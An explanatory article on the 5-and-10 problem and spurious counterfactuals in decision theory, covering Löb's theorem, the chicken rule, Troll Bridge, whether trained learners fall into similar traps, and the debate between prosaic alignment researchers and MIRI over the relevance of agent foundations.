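# Why prosaic alignment researchers consider the 5-and-10 problem irrelevant to learned AI

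## What is the 5-and-10 problem?

The 5-and-10 problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of what it means to choose well. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets, so it should take the $10. But a program that decides by proving theorems about its own behaviour can find a valid proof that if it takes the $10 it gets nothing, and therefore take the $5.

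Much of the work on the problem comes from people at or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. MIRI became known for agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research into what ideal reasoning, choice and goals are, done to help with alignment. The 5-and-10 problem is part of a branch of that research called embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and so must reason about themselves. Prosaic alignment researchers assume that advanced AI will come from methods much like today's machine learning, and some have argued that puzzles about theorem-proving agents have little to do with such AI.

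*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts an embedded agent with a person playing a video game. The player is outside the game, interacts with it only through button presses and pictures, and can compare one button with another without having to think about players. An embedded agent is part of the world it is trying to predict. Its decision is one more fact about that world, and if it predicts well enough, it will know what it is going to do before it does it. It is then hard to say what the agent means when it asks what would happen if it did something else. Philosophers call a claim about what would happen if things were different a counterfactual, and the choice between the $5 and $10 bills is about the simplest setting in which reasoning about counterfactuals can go wrong.

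### Two short programs

Demski and Garrabrant write the puzzle as a pair of programs, an agent A and a universe U. Each can refer to the other's source code, and A can refer to its own. Slightly reworded, they look like this:

```
A():
    for a long but limited time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(if A() = 5 then U() = x) and (if A() = 10 then U() = y)"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
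    if a proof turns up with x > y:   return 5
    otherwise:                        return 10

U():
    if A() = 10:   return 10
    if A() = 5:    return 5
```

The universe pays out whatever amount the agent picks. The agent searches for proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can encode statements about programs and about proofs themselves. At first sight, the search should find nothing, because taking the $5 pays 5, taking the $10 pays 10, and 5 is not greater than 10. The agent should then reach its last line and return 10.

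It doesn't, and the reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. One might expect a trustworthy formal system to prove, of any sentence P, that if P is provable then P is true. Löb showed that a system like Peano arithmetic can prove this only for those sentences P that it can prove anyway. Read in the other direction, the result is a way of getting proofs: if the system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. With □P standing for "P is provable", logicians write

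□(□P → P) → □P.

The proof uses a sentence S that amounts to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. Then the system proves "if S is provable, then P", and it can also verify that S is provable, so it proves P. Hence if S is provable, P is provable, and by the starting assumption P is then true. But "if S is provable, then P" is just S, so this reasoning has proved S. Therefore S is provable, and P follows.

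MIRI's papers often cite the theorem. In a passage that appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explained that they do so because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when "an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe", as the agent above does.

### The derivation

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". Its second half looks plainly wrong, since U() returns 10 when the agent takes the $10. P can nevertheless be derived as follows.

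1. Suppose P is provable and the search reaches the proof. P has the form the agent is looking for, with x = 5 and y = 0. Since 5 > 0, the agent returns 5.
2. If the agent returns 5, the universe returns 5. The first half of P is true.
3. If the agent returns 5, then "A() = 10" is false. In classical logic an "if … then" sentence with a false first part is true whatever its second part happens to be, so the second half of P is true as well. Logicians call this vacuous truth.
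4. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 3 use only the text of the two programs, which means that the formal system can go through them too. It proves "if P is provable, then P".
5. By Löb's theorem the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The system has proved nothing false. P is true because the agent does take the $5. The system also proves the sentence one would have hoped for, in which taking the $5 pays 5 and taking the $10 pays 10. The two sentences are compatible because together they imply only that the agent will not take the $10, which is correct. The agent doesn't use the second sentence because in it x is smaller than y.

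Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof and the general phenomenon a spurious counterfactual. *Spurious Counterfactuals* (2022), an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines a spurious counterfactual as a wrongly low valuation of an action, provable only because it is self-fulfilling. The agent avoids the action because of the low valuation, so it never collects the $10 that would have refuted the valuation.

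### What the derivation needs

The problem arises only if the agent knows its own source code and uses that knowledge. In the comments under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a web version of the same material, Demski agreed that the problem goes away if the agent reasons only about its environment and ignores what it knows about itself. Such an agent can still work out what each bill pays, because the code of U determines it. Embedded agency, however, is the attempt to do decision theory without separating the agent from its environment.

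The agent must also choose by proof search. In step 1, "the agent takes the $5" follows from "P is provable" only because the agent acts on the proof it finds. If its choice did not depend on which proofs exist, Löb's theorem would not apply.

The third requirement is that the agent read "if" as material implication, the "if" of classical logic. Step 3 relies on this reading. Nobody uses "if" that way when talking about choices, since leaving the $10 on the table doesn't make it true that the $10 was worth nothing. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show that the same feature can also raise an option's valuation. Their example is a program that always outputs "Low". One can prove in arithmetic that this program never outputs "Medium", so "if it outputs Medium, the best possible outcome follows" is also provable, and a procedure that ranks options by such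 proofs may rank Medium as the program's best option.

Trading proofs for probabilities does not remove the difficulty by itself. An agent certain that it won't take the $10 gives that action probability zero, and the usual formula for the expected value of an action then divides zero by zero. A little doubt makes the sum well defined, but it need not make it sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it predicts the misfortunes of a broken machine, and it keeps going left on that account. (Exploration, which means occasionally trying actions that currently look worse, is a different remedy and suits agents that learn.)

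Last, the agent must reach the spurious proof before it acts on a better one. The program above guarantees this, because it looks only for reasons to take the $5. Eigil Rischel, a commenter on *Decision Theory*, asked why the same argument doesn't also show that the agent takes the $10, and then worked out the answer. The agent takes the $5 if it finds a particular proof and the $10 if it doesn't, and the system can't establish in advance that the search will fail, because that would require it to prove its own consistency. Demski noted that if the programmer had swapped the roles of the two bills, Löb's theorem would have pushed the agent towards the $10.

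This makes the program look rigged, and to some extent it is. Demski's defence was that someone unfamiliar with spurious proofs could write such an agent by accident, and that people had once seriously proposed something like it. A fairer-looking design would wait for any proof about what the two actions pay and then take the better one. But every search goes through proofs in some order, and people who build theorem provers rarely consider that the order might affect which theorems are true. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traced the danger to the agent's knowledge of this order. (UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent pick the best overall policy for responding to whatever it might observe.) The argument has to get from "there is a proof" to "the agent will find that proof first", which requires the agent to know a good deal about its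 own search order.

In the simple problem, an agent that looks at short proofs first takes the $10, because what each bill pays follows from the text of U in a few lines. This precaution can fail in other problems. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) considers a universe that performs a long, pointless computation before paying out the $10. The honest proof has to trace that computation, which makes it longer, but the spurious proof can skip it because, on that proof, the agent never gets there. The spurious proof can therefore be much shorter. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs were a problem.

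### When proofs have a maximum length

A program on a real computer has to stop searching at some point. Löb's theorem in its original form concerns proofs of any length, but step 1 needs a proof that the agent can find before it stops. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed, so the derivation still works if the search limit is high enough. An agent that stops too early finds no proof, reaches the last line of its program and takes the $10, whereas one that searches long enough always takes the $5, so more computation can leave the agent with less money.

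There is also no principled way to choose the cap. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) called an earlier cap of this kind a "magic constant" because nothing in the universe program determines its value. Removing the cap is no safer, since the agent may find a silly counterfactual first, act on it, and make it true.

### Why people have no trouble taking the $10

Konstantin Surkov, a reader of MIRI's blog, raised the common objection that humans also reason about their own actions, yet take the $10 without difficulty. He asked what in human decision-making resists formalisation. Rob Bensinger copied the exchange into the comments on *Decision Theory*.

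Demski answered by reversing the case. Suppose you know that you will take the $10, and you ask what would happen if you took the $5. The question is easy if you think only about the money. It becomes odd if you also have to predict yourself, because you know you would never take the $5. You might conclude that you would have to be blind to do it. This absurd belief does no harm, because you were right to reject the $5. A formal agent can instead take the $5, know that it does, and hold an equally absurd belief about the $10. That belief costs the agent $5, and the agent cannot reason its way out of it.

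Demski granted that a human being would hardly get into this state, so Surkov was right about people. The puzzle exposes a gap in the theory of choice and is no evidence that sensible choosers are at risk. People can weigh an option they will not take, but the obvious ways of writing this down as a formal procedure fail. Ian Televan, another commenter, described his own reasoning as "selectively blind" to the contradictions in the option he was going to reject. Demski accepted the description and said that the problem was to formalise that blindness so that it reliably gives good results. He and Garrabrant say in *Embedded Agency* that they do not study the puzzle out of worry that intelligent machines will stumble over it.

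### Playing chicken with the universe

One repair adds a rule before the proof search. The agent first checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action, and if it can, it takes that action immediately. Otherwise, it finds the utility that each action provably yields and takes the action with the highest utility. Vladimir Nesov devised the rule, which he phrased as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev built it into the agent of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* under the name "playing chicken with the universe". The oracle is an imaginary device that the agent uses to find out whether a given sentence has a proof of any length.

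With this rule in place, the derivation fails at step 1, because a proof of P would no longer lead the agent to take the $5. The system can prove from the text of U that if the agent takes the $10, it gets 10. If the system could also prove P, on which the agent gets 0, it could prove that the agent does not take the $10. The new rule would then make the agent take the $10, so the system would have proved something false. As long as the system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, it cannot prove P. The agent is left with the two correct valuations and takes the $10.

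Benson-Tilsen showed that for simple agents of this kind, which have an oracle and know their own search order, the only order guaranteed to work starts by looking, for every action, for a proof that it leads to the highest possible payoff. This is equivalent to playing chicken, because a proof that the agent will not take an action is also a vacuous proof that the action leads to that payoff, and the agent would then take it.

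Benson-Tilsen did not find the rule wholly satisfactory. It protects the agent by undermining the agent's self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent able to edit its source code would keep it. Garrabrant raised a more technical problem in the comments on *Decision Theory*. The rule checks only for particular sentences, such as "I take the $5", and a theorem prover that does not draw every consequence of what it has proved might never produce that one. It might instead prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" and complete the Löb argument from there without triggering the rule.

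## Can a neural network trained by gradient descent fall into the same trap?

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In gradient descent, a training program calculates which way to change each parameter to improve the network's score, changes it slightly, and repeats. The trained network chooses an action by computing numbers from its input. It does not search for proofs about its own source code, so the Löbian derivation fails at its first step, where the agent takes the $5 because it has found a proof. The network also usually has some chance of taking either bill, and training adjusts those chances according to what its past actions earned.

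Demski makes the point about proofs himself in *Troll Bridge*, an essay on a harder, related puzzle. He sets aside typical reinforcement learning agents (agents trained by reward) because such an agent "doesn't care about proofs of what it'll do". The nearest published statement of the point about experience is alignment researcher Rohin Shah's commentary on the embedded agency material in *Alignment Newsletter 31*. Shah wrote that an AI might learn causal models, or learn from experience which ways of making decisions tend to work, and that neither solution obviously fails as systems scale up. He labelled these remarks ramblings about topics he hadn't thought about much, and he expected an agent with ordinary causal models to get many of the theory's other problems wrong.

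Neither of them works out what training would do to a choice between two bills. That step is a reconstruction, though an easy one.

### Training on the two bills

Suppose the network has one parameter, θ, and takes the $10 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Its expected reward is 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so the gradient of expected reward is 5p(1 − p). This gradient is positive for every value of θ, and it doesn't depend on any prediction the network makes about itself. At θ = 0, p is 0.5 and the gradient is 1.25, so one step with a learning rate of 1 raises θ to 1.25 and p to about 0.78.

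A network that starts out nearly sure to take the $5 learns much more slowly. At p = 0.001 the gradient is only about 0.005, and getting back to even odds takes roughly 200 steps. Real training is harder still, because the training program doesn't have the formula for expected reward and must estimate the gradient from the actions the network tries. The simplest method raises θ by 10(1 − p) after the network takes the $10 and lowers it by 5p after it takes the $5. These changes average out to the true gradient, 5p(1 − p). But at p = 0.001 the network almost always takes the $5, and each time it does, the update makes the $10 slightly less likely. Subtracting $5 from every reward before the update stops this drift, but then the network learns nothing until it happens to take the $10.

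Another common design, the value learner, stores an estimate of what each action pays. Suppose it estimates $5 for taking the $5 and, wrongly, $0 for taking the $10. If the learner is purely greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will take the $5 forever, because the $5 it receives matches its estimate and it never tries the $10.

With exploration added at a rate of 0.1, the learner picks a bill at random on one step in ten. It then takes the $10 with probability 0.05 per step, or once every 20 steps on average. If each try moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the amount received, seven tries raise it from 0 to about 5.2. The learner therefore prefers the $10 after about 140 steps.

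General results support this. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that, under suitable conditions, an agent comes to estimate the value of its own behaviour correctly, but this guarantee does not cover the actions it passes over. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues) studies value learners that become greedy in the long run. If such a learner keeps trying every action forever and settles on a policy, that policy can include only actions that are best given the policy itself. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. With the two bills, the only ratifiable policy is to take the $10. Without endless exploration, the theorem requires only that the actions the learner does take be equally good, and a learner that always takes the $5 meets this condition trivially because it takes only one action.

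The greedy learner's error resembles a spurious counterfactual in that a low valuation keeps the agent away from the experience that would correct it. But the learner's estimate is false, whereas the sentence the proof-based agent proves is vacuously true because the agent doesn't take the $10. The learner's error also depends on its initial estimate. If its estimate for the $10 had started at 6, it would have taken the $10 on the first step and kept taking it. The proof-based agent has no initial estimate that could be changed to prevent its error.

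### Is a little uncertainty enough?

An agent that is never quite sure what it will do might get the benefit of exploration without exploring. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*, a reader called Gurkenglas proposed an agent that takes each bill with at least a tiny probability ε and looks for a proof of how its payoff depends on those probabilities. If it found a proof that the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 0, it would take the $5 with probability 1 − ε and expect to earn 5 − 5ε, but it would actually earn 5 + 5ε on average. Acting on the belief would not make it true, so Löb's theorem could not supply the proof.

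Garrabrant replied that this was a small amount of exploration, since the agent really does sometimes take the $10. He thought uncertainty alone would make things worse, because nothing would justify it. But an agent that explores for long enough in the real world will eventually do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. It could instead explore very rarely and learn from simulated worlds in which its random numbers came out differently. That works only if the environment does not also learn from those worlds, because otherwise it might punish the agent in one world for what it did in another.

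He also objected that Gurkenglas had assumed payoff is linear in probability. In matching pennies, a player wins by showing the same side of a coin as the opponent. Suppose the opponent is a predictor that knows the player's probability of showing heads but not the actual result, and picks the less likely side. The player's chance of winning rises until that probability reaches one half, then falls. An agent has to distinguish this game from the choice between bills, which requires already knowing what its choice influences. Gurkenglas answered that payoff becomes linear again if "show heads with probability p" counts as an action in its own right. The two did not settle the matter.

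*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same weakness in an agent that learns. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a betting market in which simple programs called traders buy and sell contracts on the statements. Each day, the agent chooses between the two bills and takes whichever one has the higher expected payoff according to the market. One trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional contracts that put the value of the $10 below that of the $5. The agent takes the $5. The contracts about the $10 are then void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. A commenter suggested adding other traders to keep the market's probability of each action above some minimum. Another replied that this would not help, since the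 trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, whatever probability the market assigns to that action.

This is a worst case, with a trader chosen to cause trouble. Reasoning with probabilities does remove a related difficulty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses when an agent will keep its own properties over time. Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard, but the paper credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it does not stop agents that reason with probabilities. Although probabilities help there, using them doesn't show an agent how much it would get from an action it hasn't tried.

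### When exploring gives the wrong answer

If the logical-inductor agent takes every action with some small probability, it learns to take the $10 on nearly all days. *Two Major Obstacles* identifies a deeper problem with this fix. The agent can now take an action either because it expects the highest reward from it or because the exploration rule fired, and the consequences may differ. Suppose the agent gets some reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one for being *predicted* to take the $5, by a predictor that knows exactly what the agent knows. The predictor cannot tell when the agent will explore, so on exploration days the prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes. The $10 therefore always looks better, and the agent learns to take it and misses the larger reward.

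Bell and colleagues give a more everyday case. Suppose a self-driving car is tested by choosing at random each day between a careful and an aggressive driving style. Other drivers don't know which style is in use, and the careful days show fewer accidents for a modest loss of time. A whole fleet is then set to drive carefully all the time, and people learn that they can cut in front of it. The test missed this because it measured careful driving only when other drivers didn't know to expect it. Bell and colleagues cite reports of drivers bullying timid self-driving cars.

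In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds 5. A predictor who knows the agent's policy has put 10 in the closed box with probability p, where p is the agent's chance of taking the closed box alone. Taking the closed box alone yields 10p on average and taking both yields 5 + 10p, so taking both yields 5 more for any p. Averaged over the agent's policy, however, the expected reward is 5 + 5p, as with the two bills, so the best policy is to take the closed box alone every time and earn 10. A value learner that explores forever can settle only on taking both boxes, which earns 5. The sampling method that worked on the bills also fails here, because its average update is −5p(1 − p), the same size as before but in the wrong direction.

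So a learned system can reliably end up with 5 when it could have had 10, but the cause is different and involves no proof. The reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its action, which violates an assumption of ordinary reinforcement learning. If the predictor instead forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, this becomes an ordinary learning problem. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a standard value learner with an exploration rate of 0.1 learned the choice with the highest expected utility in versions of both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

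Garrabrant's last example against Gurkenglas comes closer to the original puzzle. You and a twin with identical source code each choose between the $5 and the $10, and you both get nothing if you choose differently. A theorem-prover can show that the twins act alike, which favours the $10. It can also show by Löb's theorem that the twin takes the $5, which makes the $10 worthless. Gurkenglas replied that random bits inside each twin would block both proofs.

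Learners can get stuck in this game without proving anything. If the twin takes the $10 with probability p, taking the $10 pays 10p on average and taking the $5 pays 5(1 − p), so the $10 is better only when p is above one third. Bell and colleagues analyse a game with the same proportions and find that always choosing the worse option is ratifiable. Two copies that start out mostly taking the $5 can stay there, because whenever they explore by taking the $10, they find again that it pays badly. This learned case looks the most like the original trap, although economists would call it an ordinary coordination failure.

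Some researchers are trying to build learners that handle such environments. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly. Its agent plans for the lowest expected reward its beliefs allow, rather than committing to a single probability distribution over outcomes. How rewards are assigned also matters. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that wants a high score from an overseer who computes the expected utility of its actions. Both the agent's decision theory and the overseer's then guide the agent's behaviour, and the situation determines which one its choices reflect.

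### Troll Bridge

A proof-based agent can avoid the 5-and-10 problem by playing chicken with the universe, but agents protected in this way still go wrong in Troll Bridge, a problem whose results Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge and gain 10, or stay away and get 0. If it crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, this means crossing while its logic is inconsistent.

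The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Suppose it can prove that crossing yields −10 but crosses anyway. It must also have proved that crossing yields something better, so its logic is inconsistent and the troll destroys the bridge. Hence if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing yields −10, so it does not cross.

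An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove its own logic consistent, so its caution is defensible. Demski therefore gives a version with probabilities. This agent crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of zero (a form of the chicken rule), and otherwise maximises expected utility. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. The agent becomes certain that crossing would destroy the bridge, rather than weighing a small risk against a gain of 10, and it would refuse to cross even if the explosion would lower its utility by only 0.000001. In a later issue of his newsletter, Shah called this strange reasoning about counterfactuals and said one would expect the agent to be uncertain whether its reasoning was consistent.

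Learning and exploration aren't enough to keep an agent out of the trap if it also acts on proofs about itself. If the troll also punishes exploratory crossings, a logical-inductor agent may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing.

An ordinary reinforcement learner can also fail at the bridge, because every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion. But if its initial estimate for crossing is high enough, it crosses on purpose from the start and gets across safely. Demski considers this the key difference, since the agent in Troll Bridge cannot escape its confidence in disaster, whatever it believed at first. If the troll demanded a history of successful crossings, no learner could ever get across. Demski thinks that would prove little, because a learner that avoids something that has hurt it every time is behaving sensibly.

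He does not present the troll as a likely danger either. In the comments he says that such scenarios aren't high on his list of concerns and that they are useful for testing theories of counterfactuals. He later came to think that the right theory might make the problem easy. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that rational agents may hold a wide range of subjective beliefs about the consequences of their actions. If so, an agent could prove that crossing implies disaster and still cross, so the Löbian argument fails at that step.

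### Learners that predict themselves

An ordinary reinforcement learner has no model of itself that could go wrong, but some newer designs include one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe. Such an agent assigns probabilities to possible universes, each containing an agent and its surroundings. It prefers the action that would lead it to expect the best outcome if it learned it had taken that action. This lets it cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, because its cooperation is evidence that the copy cooperates.

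An agent of this kind has to work out what would follow from actions it expects not to take. In the most general version, the agent assigns some probability to every computable universe, and more to simpler ones. Some of those universes contain an agent that takes the unexpected action, so the action has a positive probability and the calculation never divides by zero. But that probability may be tiny, and the action's calculated value then depends on whatever else is true in those universes. Demski and Garrabrant illustrated this problem with an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it.

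The theory's main guarantee doesn't remove the worry either. If the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, its predictions converge to the truth about what happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a state in which each one's policy is the best response to its own subjective beliefs. As they describe it, that condition seems to allow an agent that always takes the $5, correctly predicts that it will, and never tests its low estimate of the $10. Such an agent would be in the same position as the greedy value learner, except that it would also have a model of itself.

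Today's language models are only partly like this. They are first trained to predict text, and a model that acts can in principle also predict its own actions. But Meulemans and colleagues note that developers typically use the predictor only as a starting point, then improve its behaviour directly with ordinary reinforcement learning.

So far, experiments on self-modelling in trained systems have addressed other questions. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) propose testing agents in a set of environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would hypothetically do. They argue that an agent must reflect on itself to do well across many of these environments, so its average score measures how well it self-reflects.

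*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that signals of how similar language models are to each other can induce them to cooperate. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Two models answering at random would agree about 34.1% of the time. The questions test both attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma, and competence, such as whether someone about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should wear a sleep mask. The answers show which decision theory a model favours when answering questions, but they are not evidence that it would undervalue an action because it expects not to take it.

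By 2026 language models also write proofs that proof-checking software accepts. Unlike the agent in the puzzle, a model that proves a theorem about prime numbers isn't proving something about itself, and it outputs the proof rather than using it to choose an action. But an engineer could write a program that uses a model to find proofs about the payoffs of the program's own actions, then takes the action with the best proven payoff. The Löbian arguments would fully apply to that program, even though a neural network found the proofs.

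## Does a theory of ideal reasoners help anyone understand learned AI?

A trained network can make bad decisions even if it proves nothing about itself, and a theory of good decision-making might help people understand why. Agent foundations research could therefore be useful for learned AI even if no network ever reproduces the 5-and-10 problem. MIRI and its critics in machine learning have mainly debated whether the research is useful in this way.

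### Christiano's case for starting with existing methods

In November 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked what would follow if people built human-level AI without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He called such a system prosaic AGI (artificial general intelligence) and put the chance of it being built at better than one in ten. He expected it to come from reinforcement learning, but nobody knew how to make a reinforcement learner carry out human wishes rather than maximise an easily calculated reward. If such a system ran a business for profit, he argued, the shareholders might do well while they controlled the hardware and the reward signal, but they would have no ready way to make a system much more powerful than themselves act in their interests.

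Christiano thought researchers could work on this problem almost as well in 2016 as they could once the AI was built. They did not know details such as the network's architecture, but he argued that the benefit of knowing them was limited. If the most likely design has a probability of one quarter, researchers who assume that design will be right a quarter of the time, so knowing the design in advance could make their work at most four times as productive. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years, and AI that arrived early was more likely to be prosaic.

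Christiano concluded that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody could align such a system without understanding intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because one has to rule out every possible approach. He added that if they were right, people needed strong evidence of it early, because they would then have to coordinate to avoid building such systems.

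Christiano addressed decision theory more directly in a comment on an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Many decision theories are reflectively consistent, so an agent using one sees no reason to switch to another. An AI's builders therefore seem to have to pick the right one at the start. Christiano instead imagined an AI that defers to humans, so that it could use a wrong decision theory for a while and end up with a better one. On this view, users could fix the mistake of an AI that took the $5. He saw some merit in the worry that strange situations, such as blackmail by distant superintelligences, could make even a temporary mistake harmful. But he thought humans might handle those situations about as badly as the AI would, so he considered them a separate and less urgent problem.

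Christiano also listed a reason for studying decision theory that doesn't depend on which theory the AI uses. People may need to know how effective decision-making works to understand what their agents are doing. Otherwise, programs whose reasoning they don't understand may outcompete those they do. MIRI explained its work in similar terms.

### The exchange with Bensinger

Rob Bensinger wrote in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI worked on decision theory because counterfactuals and related puzzles were holes in the best available account of good reasoning, not because it wanted to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". He compared the situation to building a machine that reasons with probabilities before anyone has worked out probability theory. The builders might succeed by trial and error, as evolution did in producing humans, but they couldn't tell in advance which designs were promising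 or trace a fault to its root cause. Likewise, discovering the law of gravity looks nothing like building a rocket, but rocket engineers are much better off knowing the law.

Bensinger also quoted a formulation by Nate Soares of MIRI. In it, f is a function that takes an AI's next action and returns how good the universe would be if the AI took it. The AI's task is to find an action that makes f large. It can't compute f exactly, so its builders need a theory of uncertainty about the results of computations. They also need to know which function f is, and that depends on what "if the AI took it" means. The 5-and-10 agent gets f wrong because it treats that "if" as material implication.

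Shah replied that this made sense to him, but that he wasn't going to switch to decision theory. He was better suited to machine learning, and he doubted that agent foundations would help much with the first powerful AI systems. Those systems might not resemble the good reasoners that MIRI studies, and the theory might not be ready in time. He found it plausible, but no more plausible than the opposite, that aligning AI *much* more powerful than humans would take the kind of understanding MIRI was after. But he expected people to build more modest systems first, make them safe by working directly on machine learning techniques, and use them to help solve agent foundations before going further. He suspected that this was his main disagreement with MIRI. In an August 2019 interview, he gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people,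 even without extra effort from those most worried about the long-term future. His main reason was that he expected AI to develop gradually enough for researchers to correct problems as they arose.

A commenter called gsastry asked what it would mean for decision theory "not to apply" to a system, since one could use it to reason about any AI, whatever its design. Shah replied that he was fairly confident that ordinary machine learning ideas explain AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go program) and OpenAI Five (a team of networks that plays the video game Dota 2) better than updateless decision theory or logical induction do. In updateless decision theory, an agent chooses whole policies, while logical induction assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. With less confidence, he predicted that whatever agent foundations had achieved by the time of the first powerful AI systems would do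 little to explain those systems either.

Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, accepted the point about AlphaGo but thought Shah had compared it with the wrong theories. In his view, people who build systems such as AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, rely a good deal on probability theory, game theory and causal decision theory. AlphaGo's design supports him. The program looks ahead through possible moves and uses a trained network to estimate the chance of winning from the positions it reaches, which is an expected-value calculation. It learned partly by playing against itself, and game theory explains why that makes sense in a two-player contest. Filan's question was whether embedded agency could succeed as well as the classical theories had, and then have as much influence.

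Shah said he had meant his less confident claim to cover that case. If embedded agency succeeded and significantly shaped the first powerful AI, he would count the claim as false. This would surprise him if powerful AI came soon, and he was unsure what to expect if it took longer. He also pointed out that if nobody can build powerful AI without agent foundations, little is lost by leaving the subject for later. The danger is that people can build it without the theory and the result is a catastrophe. He therefore concentrated on that possibility, and on powerful AI arriving soon. Filan found this sensible. He had been annoyed because Shah seemed to infer "advanced AI won't" from "AlphaGo doesn't use updateless decision theory".

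That inference would be bad, and Shah didn't need it. But Filan's examples also show that engineers can't use a theory until it gives them something a network can learn to estimate, such as expected value. Work on the 5-and-10 problem had shown what goes wrong when an agent reads "if" as material implication, but it hadn't produced a replacement that anyone could train a network to compute.

### Is there an ideal to approximate?

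gsastry agreed with both of Shah's claims, though less confidently, and offered two reasons why MIRI might still be right. One compares an ideal reasoner to a Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine that wastes nothing. No real engine can be more efficient than a Carnot engine working between the same temperatures. Between 500 and 300 kelvin, for example, the limit is 1 − 300/500, or 40%. Nobody can build a Carnot engine, but the idea tells engineers how much room for improvement a real engine has. A theory of ideal reasoning might do something similar for AI.

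Shah was unsure whether such an ideal reasoner exists. Even if it does, people would have to identify it, understand it deeply and use it to improve machine learning before someone built powerful AI another way. If powerful AI comes soon, there is less time for each step, and the AI is more likely to consist of "messy" deep learning systems that are hard to analyze with this kind of theory. The 5-and-10 problem also weakens the analogy with Carnot's limit. That limit is useful because physicists can calculate it, but the problem shows that decision theorists don't yet know how their ideal agent should evaluate the action it rejects.

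gsastry's other reason involves money pumps. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, and can end up with the item they started with and less money. A more capable AI should be harder to exploit like this, and so closer to an ideal agent. Shah accepted that, and he also agreed that one could more often describe an advanced AI as maximising the expected value of some utility function. But the function needn't be simple, and the AI needn't calculate expected values internally. He would be extremely surprised if a powerful AI that was told to "make paperclips" turned out to care only about the number of paperclips at the end of time.

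Shah referred gsastry to Richard Ngo's essay *Realism about rationality* (2018), which questions whether intelligence has a neat theory at all. Ngo contrasts momentum, which physicists define with a precise equation, with evolutionary fitness. Biology makes little sense without fitness, but nobody can write down a simple formula for an organism's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo uses "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence is more like momentum. People who hold this view find it natural to think there is an "ideal" decision theory, or that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no visible harm. Ngo was more sceptical of such ideas because intelligence in humans, animals and neural networks looks messy, but he did not call them all false. He presented the essay more as an explanation of his position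 than as a defence of it.

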